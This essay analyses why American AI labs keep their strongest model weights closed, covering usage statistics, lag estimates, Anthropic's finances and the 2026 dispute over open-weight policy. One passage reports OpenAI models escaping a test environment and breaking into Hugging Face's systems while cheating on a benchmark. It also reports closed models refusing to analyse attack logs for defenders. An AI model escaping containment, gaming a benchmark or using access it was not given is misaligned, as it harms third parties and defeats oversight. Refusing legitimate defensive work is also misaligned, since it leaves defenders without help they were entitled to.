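# Why American AI labs publish few of their strongest model weights, and whether policy could change that

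## What an open-weight release is and how far American releases lag

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are free for anyone to download. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies make most of the strongest ones. The leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to their best models but keep the weights private. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some weaker models, and Meta, Nvidia and Amazon have published larger ones. Researchers and officials disagree about how much China's lead in open-weight models matters and whether more American releases would be good, since criminals and rival states can download published models too.

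### What a downloader gets

A language model is a long series of multiplications and additions that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training adjusts. During training, computers run the model over an enormous amount of text, compare its predictions with what follows, and change the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds adjust the weights in a similar way, using worked tasks and rated answers. The developer pays for training once, but inference, which means running the finished model to produce output, costs money with every use. A company that publishes its weights gives away the result of that training, though people who download them still need computers to run the model.

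Customers of a closed model send text to its owner's service and get text back. The owner sets the price and can change or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has their own copy. Dunivin's *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that scientists can archive such a model, test it independently, run it locally or through another provider, and adapt it to special needs. For businesses, Fortune (2026) mentions lower cost, more room for customisation, and more assurance that nobody is using their data to train a competing product. Open weights also create a safety risk. Downloaders can remove a model's guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

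Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is training it further, for a much shorter time, on material for a particular task. The result is a derivative of the original. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek combined the two to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a popular download, by fine-tuning a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from its own much larger model, R1. Distillation needs only outputs, so even a closed model can be distilled by anyone who can get enough answers from it.

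Developers give the size of a model in parameters, which for practical purposes are its weights. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing component selects only a few blocks of the network to process each token (a word or part of a word). The total number of parameters in such a model determines how much memory it needs, and the number active for each token roughly determines how much arithmetic that token takes. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion total and 55 billion active parameters, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*. Even at one byte per parameter, Ergo needs more than a terabyte of memory, far more than a personal computer has.

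This is why many users of open-weight models never download them and instead pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reported that customers can download Ergo's weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, or use the model through Amazon's Bedrock service. Hosts that did not train a model have no training costs to recover, so competition among them can push its price towards the cost of running it. The market for hosts is small but growing. Among the AI-buying customers of Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, the share that paid such platforms rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July, Fortune reported.

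What a downloader may legally do depends on the licence. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow commercial use and modification with few conditions, but Ergo's is more restrictive. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), anyone may run, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model without a fee, subject to an acceptable use policy, but a company whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Amazon to sell Ergo as a hosted service. A large bank can therefore run Ergo for its own staff without asking Amazon, but Amazon has a say over which large hosts can sell it in competition with Bedrock.

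Weights alone do not reveal how the developer made them. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and training recipe, so others can rebuild it or check whether test questions leaked into the training data. The best-known examples are the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Amazon calls Ergo a "fully open-weights model", but that phrase covers only the weights. Dunivin warns against equating open weights with open science because training data and development procedures often stay unavailable.

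### Who uses American and Chinese open models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), published in April 2026, has the most detailed count, covering about 1,500 language models from the main developers. It grew out of the ATOM Project, which argues for more funding of American open models, so Lambert and Brand have a stake in the result. But they publish the list of models they track, and much of the underlying data is public.

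Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its developer has its headquarters and use four kinds of measure:

- downloads from Hugging Face;
- derivatives, meaning new fine-tuned versions whose makers name the parent model on Hugging Face;
- hosted use, in tokens, of each month's ten busiest open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to many models;
- performance, from Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, and from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

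Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million, and European models 163 million. The Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The Chinese share of hosted use, measured in tokens, rose faster, from 2.8% to 72.7% in the fourteen months to January 2026. Chinese models have also led in performance since December 2024, when DeepSeek published V3, but by a much smaller margin. Lambert and Brand think this difference makes sense because people who want an open model tend to choose the best one, so a small lead in quality can become a large lead in use.

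Alibaba accounts for most of the Chinese lead in downloads. Its Qwen models had 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. All other Chinese developers together had about 210 million, less than half of the 476 million for Meta's Llama family.

Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand's figures count every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests, which may fetch the same small model repeatedly. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, roughly as many as all the models from six other developers, including OpenAI and Nvidia. Lambert and Brand's newsletter, Interconnects, has described spikes of 10 million or more for a single model. They filtered such spikes out of the data only up to July 2025, and nearly all of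 the Chinese lead built up after that.

Download counts can also understate use. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people counts as one download. Cloud providers keep their own copies, and some users download models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens within about a month of its release in December 2025, without a comparable rise on the download charts. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, though, and its customers may not be typical. All the measures show a shift in the same direction, so that direction looks solid, but I am less confident about the size of the shift.

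More recent download totals show no American recovery. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026 up to mid-August, while Alibaba's models passed 3 billion in six months. These figures cover different periods and probably a wider set of models than Lambert and Brand's, so they can't be treated as a continuation of the earlier series.

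Scientific papers provide a check on download counts. Dunivin searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to discard false matches ("Solar" usually refers to energy, not the model) and papers that only mention a model. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model in the research itself. Papers that compare many models routinely include open ones, so Dunivin looked separately at papers that used a single model family. In the first half of 2026, 44% of those papers used an open-weight family, and 61% of that open-weight group used a Chinese one, mostly Qwen. Llama appeared in 8.6% of all single-family papers, Google's Gemma in 1.9% and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7%.

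Much of that 61% comes from scientists in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Among the papers with no visible link, 18.5% used a non-Chinese open-weight model, twice the share that used a Chinese one. Affiliations are missing for many of the papers, especially recent ones that used Qwen, and publication trails the work by months. Still, it is far from established that Chinese open models lead among scientists outside China.

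### How many months behind

A lag in months compares dates at equal capability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the simplest formula. If an open model with score S comes out on date D, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S, then

lag = D − T.

The lag in months differs from the gap in points on a given day. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level, but the best closed model by then scored 60, nine points higher.

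Epoch AI, a research institute, uses a more elaborate method that allows for noise in the scores. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It tested this by randomly resampling the benchmark results many times and recalculating the scores, and it counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

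The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points. The 5% rule favors open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required a higher central estimate. A rough calculation supports the longer figure. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a rise of 8 points takes nearly seven months. Epoch's previous estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still gave four months as the latest general estimate in late November 2026, and put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

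*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a simpler calculation for December that separates American models from Chinese ones. It applies the D − T formula to Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lags on the day the weights came out were as follows.

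| Model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | mid-2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

Meta's 2024 release was closer to the frontier of its day than Ergo is to today's. Five releases are too few to establish a trend, but they show that an American company has published a model near the frontier before.

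All these estimates of the lag may be too short. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed labs do not always release their best models. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or held-out answers. The gap between the best closed and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. That comparison counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Counting only open models whose weights were already public, the gap was 26 points. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reported that by early December, after new closed releases, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi by 65 to 47.

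Private tests are probably only part of the explanation, because the new index also has harder tasks. Kimi scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, even though Amazon lists that benchmark as public. Yet Kimi led every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public.

The same lag can also matter more commercially at some times than at others. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can handle many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. The lags of R1 and Kimi K3 differed by only about a month. By the time of Kimi K3, a model three months behind was good enough to compete for customers.

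### Few, weak or late

People who complain about American open models may mean that American labs publish few of them, that the models are weak, or that they are released late, and the evidence is different for each complaint.

Ergo's 175-day lag means that it scores about as well as a closed model from June. Amazon didn't delay publishing the weights, which it released on the day it introduced the model. A company would have much the same lag whether it released a six-month-old flagship or released a new, weaker model immediately, so we can't tell from this kind of lag whether anyone held weights back. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were briefly delayed. Artificial Analysis had tested the model by 27 October, and the weights were released on 4 November.

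There is better evidence that American open models are weak, at least compared with Chinese ones. In a Stanford analysis of 2025 that The Decoder covered, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model on Arena. In mid-2026 Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, then the top American open model, scored about 48 on Artificial Analysis's index against 53.9 for China's Kimi K2.6, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*. At the start of that year, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* said the United States could well have the smartest open models again in 2026. By December the United States had narrowed the gap but was still behind.

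In tests that Amazon (2026) published, Ergo scored 74.2% on the public coding benchmark DeepSWE, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro at 77.9%, and trailed Kimi by much more on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On software tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4%, ahead of Kimi at 58.6% and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, at 55.3%. Amazon chose those tasks, and they may suit its own model. Even so, Ergo is weak only compared with current closed models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which scored 85.3% on the same tasks.

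American companies release the weights of many models. Lambert and Brand track nine American developers and thirteen Chinese ones, and Google, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon all released weights in 2026. There is also demand for American models. Six months after its release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about twenty times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size class had at the same age. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below the tenth-ranked model in its own class by the same measure.

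American companies rarely publish the weights of their flagship models. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. Among open models, however, the best Chinese one is about three months ahead of the best American one in Raschka's comparison. The order reverses because the strongest American models are closed. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on Artificial Analysis's October index, and neither company had published the weights of any of the five.

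## Anthropic: why a company that sells access keeps its weights private

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and keeps their weights private. Most other large AI companies also sell chips, cloud services or advertising, and a free model can help sell those. Anthropic has little to sell except its models, so it is the clearest case of a company that would lose money by publishing their weights. Its finances are unusually well documented because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The prospectus for that sale, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October.

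### What Anthropic sells and what it owes

Anthropic earns its revenue from subscriptions and from usage billed by the token. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising in the filing and no plan for any. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

Until recently, this business spent more on computing than it earned in revenue. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents. Revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion, computing cost $5.6 billion, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, its only one in the six quarters it disclosed.

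*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three companies have invested in Anthropic, supply its computing and compete with it. If Anthropic published Claude's weights under a permissive licence, the three companies could keep selling Claude to the same customers without paying Anthropic. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so these customers spent about $1.7 billion each on average. Customers of that size could afford to run their own copies of Claude.

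If Anthropic's revenue fell, its bills would not fall with it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion of computing contracts, of which Anthropic cannot cancel 70% by value. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Many customers, however, pay by use and have not committed to stay.

Cheap open models already threaten this business. In July 2026, a million tokens of output (about 750,000 words) cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Some customers now save the expensive models for the hardest work. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, put the cost of building a web browser from scratch at a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, and $1,339 with the work split between Cursor's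 own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

Anthropic acknowledges the danger of commoditisation, meaning that customers come to see competing models as interchangeable and buy on price. It is the first threat that Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* drew from the company's prospectus. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open models don't need to win market share to set the price, presumably because a customer with a usable alternative can bargain.

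So far, though, open models have done limited visible damage to Anthropic's business. Its revenue rose by another 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Growth had been much faster in the second quarter, but Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on Claude's quality relative to rival closed models. New model pricing and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), but competition from OpenAI could explain that reduction just as well as competition from open models.

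### When publishing pays

A company gains by publishing a model's weights if

C + S > M + L + X + R

where each term is an expected amount of money over the same period:

- C is the gain from complements, which are products that sell better when the model is free;
- S is any subsidy for publishing;
- M is the margin the company loses on selling access;
- L is the cost of legal exposure;
- X is the cost to the company of misuse;
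- R is the cost of helping rivals.

The formula shows when publishing is profitable, not whether it is good for the world. Users' savings from a free model count only if some of the money reaches the developer. Likewise, if criminals use the model to do $1 billion of damage and nobody can trace or sue the developer, X may be close to zero.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose a lab sells 200 trillion tokens a year from its flagship at $10 per million, and serving them costs $2 per million. Its margin is

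200 million × ($10 − $2) = $1.6 billion a year.

The lab then publishes the weights. Competition among hosts pushes the price down to $2.50, and the lab keeps a quarter of the volume. It now earns

50 million × ($2.50 − $2) = $25 million a year.

Publishing the weights has cost the lab $1.575 billion a year, about 98% of its margin. Complementary products and subsidies would have to replace that money and also cover any losses from legal exposure, misuse or help to rivals.

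A year-old model is much cheaper to give away. If it sells 20 trillion tokens at $3 per million tokens, with the same serving cost, it earns $20 million a year. After release, at $2.50 and a quarter of the volume, it earns $2.5 million, a direct loss of $17.5 million. But some flagship customers may decide that the cheaper old model is good enough. If the flagship loses 5% of its margin this way, the total loss rises by $80 million to $97.5 million.

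The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. All figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars a year.

| Case | Margin before | Margin after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship, as above | 1,600 | 25 | 1,575 |
| Flagship, but the lab keeps all its customers at $2.50 | 1,600 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Flagship, but total use grows tenfold and the lab keeps a quarter | 1,600 | 250 | 1,350 |
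| Flagship, but a restrictive licence holds the price at $5 and the lab keeps half its volume | 1,600 | 300 | 1,300 |
| Flagship, but rivals had already forced the price down to $4 | 400 | 25 | 375 |
| Year-old model alone | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Year-old model, counting the effect on the flagship | 1,620 | 1,522.5 | 97.5 |

How much a lab would lose by releasing its flagship's weights depends mostly on how far the price stood above the serving cost before release. The lab's share of the market afterward hardly matters, because so little margin would be left to share, and even a large increase in use from cheaper tokens would not help much. A lab whose model already faces good, cheap competition has much less to lose, so companies behind the frontier have a better reason to publish than the leader does.

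The estimate for the old model depends most on the assumed 5% loss of flagship sales. Each percentage point of the flagship's margin is worth $16 million, so a loss above about 1.1% would outweigh the old model's own lost margin. Nobody outside the companies knows the true figure. Cursor's browser estimate suggests that it could be well above 5% for coding, where customers can give the easier parts of a job to a cheaper model. The loss would be smaller if good open models had already taken that work. Rare, large costs also matter more for the old model. A 1% chance of a $10 billion legal bill has an expected cost of $100 million, which is small compared with the flagship's lost margin but more than the old model's $97.5 million total.

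The assumption about hosts is the least certain. An open-weight model can stay expensive, at least at first. Kimi K3 is priced at $15, perhaps because it costs more to run or because few hosts were ready to serve it. A licence that restricts large hosts, as Amazon's does for Ergo, can also slow the fall in price. But the lab still loses $1.3 billion in the fourth row of the table, which allows for these possibilities.

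The example leaves out the cost of training because the lab has already paid it, but that cost matters when the lab decides whether to train another model. A lab that expected to earn $25 million a year from its next flagship could not pay for the training out of sales, so a lab that always published its weights would need another source of money.

Anthropic has more at stake than the example suggests. Its revenue exceeded its computing costs by about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $24 billion a year at that rate. If those costs include training, its margin on access is higher. Losing even 5% of $24 billion would come to $1.2 billion a year. On the other side of the formula, Anthropic has few complements. Its best-known products besides the chatbot, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, are mostly ways of buying access to the models, and other companies could build similar tools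 on published weights. Nvidia, by contrast, offers cheap open models mainly to sell more chips, according to an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

### Rivals who learn from the outputs

Closed weights don't protect Anthropic completely, because a rival can buy enough of Claude's answers to train a model to imitate it, which is called distillation. This takes much less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. The rival's model will usually be weaker than Claude, but it can be much cheaper, and the rival may publish its weights.

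Anthropic bans accounts that collect its models' output on an industrial scale, but often only after they have taken a great deal of it. A footnote to the company's policy statement, which PPC Land summarised, describes large numbers of fake accounts that keep changing. The company says no single firm can solve the problem.

Distillers are also paying customers. Anthropic disclosed that customers it had identified as breaking its policies or terms of service brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of that revenue came from distillation, though the category also covers other violations. Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

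In the example, a distiller who buys a trillion tokens at $10 per million gives the lab a one-time margin of $8 million. If the distilled model then takes 1% of the flagship's margin, the lab loses $16 million a year. The lab would have been better off refusing the sale, but it can't easily tell a distiller from an ordinary heavy user.

Publishing weights would make the problem worse. Someone with the weights can generate as many answers as their computers allow, with no account to ban. They can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, and a smaller model learns more from those probabilities than from the finished text. Or they can skip distillation and fine-tune the model itself. All this adds to R in the formula, the help to rivals, and is one reason publishing even an old model may cost more than its sales suggest.

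It is much less clear how far distillation explains the strength of Chinese models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot put them ahead. American officials have made similar accusations, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. But a lag of a few months can have other causes, including good research, so it doesn't show how much a developer copied. Several bills in Congress target distillation, and advocates of open models fear that such laws would also affect independently developed models.

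### The letter of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 in mid-2026 turned these commercial worries into a political dispute. The Chinese open-weight model was close to the American frontier at a fraction of the price, and some US officials reportedly wanted to restrict such models. A group of companies responded with an open letter on 24 July. Its first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

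The signatories first argue that open weights have economic benefits. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Open weights also create competition in models, cloud services, chips and applications, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

The second part of the case is about security. The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models that they can inspect and adapt. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

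An incident that same month supports part of this. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Keeping weights closed had not prevented the attack. Commercial closed models then refused to analyse the attack logs for security reasons, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports. However, a closed lab could address such refusals by loosening restrictions for verified defenders. The incident is also weak evidence about biology, where a defence can take much longer than an attack.

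The signatories asked the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also wanted targeted legal remedies for unlawful extraction from closed models, but no broad limits on distillation. The letter doesn't commit signatories to publish any weights, so a closed lab could sign it and give up almost nothing.

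Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, after at first staying out. More companies followed, and the later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250 names, not including Anthropic's.

For most of the signatories, a cheap model is either a complement to what they sell or an input to it. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell sell the hardware that models run on. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave rent out computing, while Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten host other developers' open models. Uber, DoorDash and Spotify buy AI or build it into services they sell. Meta, Mistral, Reflection and Arcee publish models themselves. These interests explain why so many companies agreed so quickly, though they don't refute the arguments.

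OpenAI fits this pattern least well. Like Anthropic, it makes much of its money by selling access, and Axios had described the two companies as united in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI has already published a weaker model, gpt-oss, and could support open weights in general without putting its flagship at risk. We can therefore infer little from its signature about what it would publish.

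### Amodei's reply

On 27 July Anthropic published a reply under Amodei's name. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, help competition in at least some markets and give customers more control.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. The worst case might be a model that a company trains in secret and hands to the Chinese army. His second fear is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to these risks because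 guardrails are hard to apply, nobody can monitor use, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights after release. But he argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and stricter action against smuggling;
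- policies to deter industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety tests, before release, for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He rejected the signatories' claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was that a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well. He wants tests to settle such questions case by case.

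The strongest safety argument for keeping weights closed is that the company can still withdraw the model. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can change the model or switch it off for everyone. Once weights are published, a mistake in the safety assessment is permanent. This argument supports caution with capabilities that nobody has yet released, but it is much weaker when an equally capable model is already on Hugging Face. It also does not imply that every release is dangerous, and Amodei accepts this.

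### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that companies bend rules meant to serve the public to their own advantage. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", PPC Land reported. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* noted that when Anthropic declined to sign the letter, critics including Sacks accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business. In November, dozens of researchers, founders and scientists signed an open letter with a similar charge of "self-serving regulation", according to *Anthropic’s record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety* (Ma, 2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

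Anthropic's public position contradicts the crudest form of the charge, which is that it wants a ban. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models, even though it would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors and he admits it would protect American AI companies. The one piece of evidence on the other side comes from an anonymous source, cited in PPC Land's account of earlier Axios reporting, who said that leading labs or allies of theirs pressed officials for a ban on open-source models roughly two to four times a year. The source did not name Anthropic. If Anthropic was one of those labs, Amodei's denial would be false, but the evidence so far is too thin to show that.

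A subtler version of the charge is that the three measures would protect Anthropic even without a ban. Chip controls would slow the companies that make most of the strongest open models. But they would also slow work on closed Chinese models, including secret military ones, so they fit Amodei's main fear at least as well as Anthropic's commercial interest. Nvidia, which sells the chips and led the campaign for the letter, would bear part of the cost.

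Action against distillation would protect Anthropic's margin most directly, though it would cost the company some revenue in the short run. Amodei and the signatories both favour targeted legal and commercial remedies, so they are closer on this issue than their public quarrel suggests. They could still disagree about when ordinary use of a model's outputs becomes theft.

Mandatory testing could do the most to keep American weights closed. Even if the rule applied equally to open and closed models, it would probably be harder on open ones. If two models contained the same knowledge about making pathogens, the closed one could pass while the open one failed. The closed model's developer can pass the test by showing that its filters block dangerous requests and that it monitors accounts. For the open model, the tester has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, which is why OpenAI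 tried fine-tuning gpt-oss for harmful purposes before publishing it.

That difference would reflect a real difference in risk, so it would not by itself prove regulatory capture. But it would leave the market for the most capable models to companies that sell access, and Anthropic would benefit whatever its motives. Amodei says testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. Until it is global, an American rule could stop American companies from publishing strong models while Chinese ones remained available to download.

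The policies Anthropic has supported make pure self-interest less likely. It backed a Massachusetts bill that would subject frontier developers like itself to independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reporting and civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules only for developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research and capital spending, which would have exempted most start-ups. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that tighter regulation in the West could let competitors in less regulated places grow faster. But a company with more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments can afford testing far more easily than a start-up whose first strong model crosses the threshold.

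### Can commercial and safety motives be told apart?

For a new flagship model, Anthropic's commercial and safety motives mostly can't be told apart, because both favor keeping the weights private. Amodei set out his two fears in a January 2026 essay, before Kimi K3 put pressure on prices, so he did not invent them in response to that pressure. But Anthropic was already selling access to closed models by then, and its business and its beliefs could have reinforced each other from the start.

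Anthropic's legal structure gives its directors some freedom to publish weights at a loss, or to withhold a model that would be profitable to publish. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't simply force Anthropic to keep its weights private for profit.

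Anthropic has sometimes accepted losses for its principles. In February 2026 it refused Pentagon demands to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then labelled it a supply chain risk, though a judge blocked the blacklisting in March. But Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow its frontier development on its own, because it would lose to rivals. Both examples show how the company balances money against safety, but neither involves publishing model weights.

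Old models are a better test of whether safety explains Anthropic's closed weights. Once an open model as capable as an old Claude is available, publishing that Claude should add little to the risk of misuse. If safety were the only obstacle, Anthropic would probably publish some of its old models. It keeps them closed, which fits the commercial explanation better, since a free Claude could draw customers away from the paid ones. Safety could still be the reason, because attackers could use an old Claude's weights to look for weaknesses it shares with newer versions, and Anthropic may know of dangerous abilities that public benchmarks miss. The safety explanation would be easier to believe if Anthropic said which old models it considered unsafe to publish, and why.

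An offer of money would distinguish the motives more clearly. If the government covered all the margin Anthropic would lose by publishing an old model's weights, including lost flagship sales, a purely commercial company would accept, while one that feared misuse would still refuse. Such an offer is hardly realistic for the flagship, because it would have to be about $24 billion a year at mid-2026 rates and grow with Anthropic's sales.

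## OpenAI's gpt-oss: an open model kept below the paid ones

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has published language models that anyone can download. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which were weaker than the flagship model it launched the same week. It appears not to have published a stronger general-purpose model since. OpenAI's safety reasoning is easier to examine than Anthropic's because it tested how much harm malicious users could do with the models before releasing them.

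### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version because it feared misuse. It released smaller versions first, and the largest came out 264 days after the announcement (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). From GPT-3 until 2025, OpenAI kept the weights of its new language models private, though it published other kinds of model, including Whisper, which transcribes speech.

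In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the board in an email that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, before Stability AI or another company did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email became public in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog. By Altman's reasoning, R, the loss from helping rivals in the formula for when publishing is worthwhile, can be negative, because a free model from a leading company can take away the market that a weaker company hoped to enter. GPT-3 was more than two years old by then, so OpenAI would have given up little, but it published no such model for almost three years.

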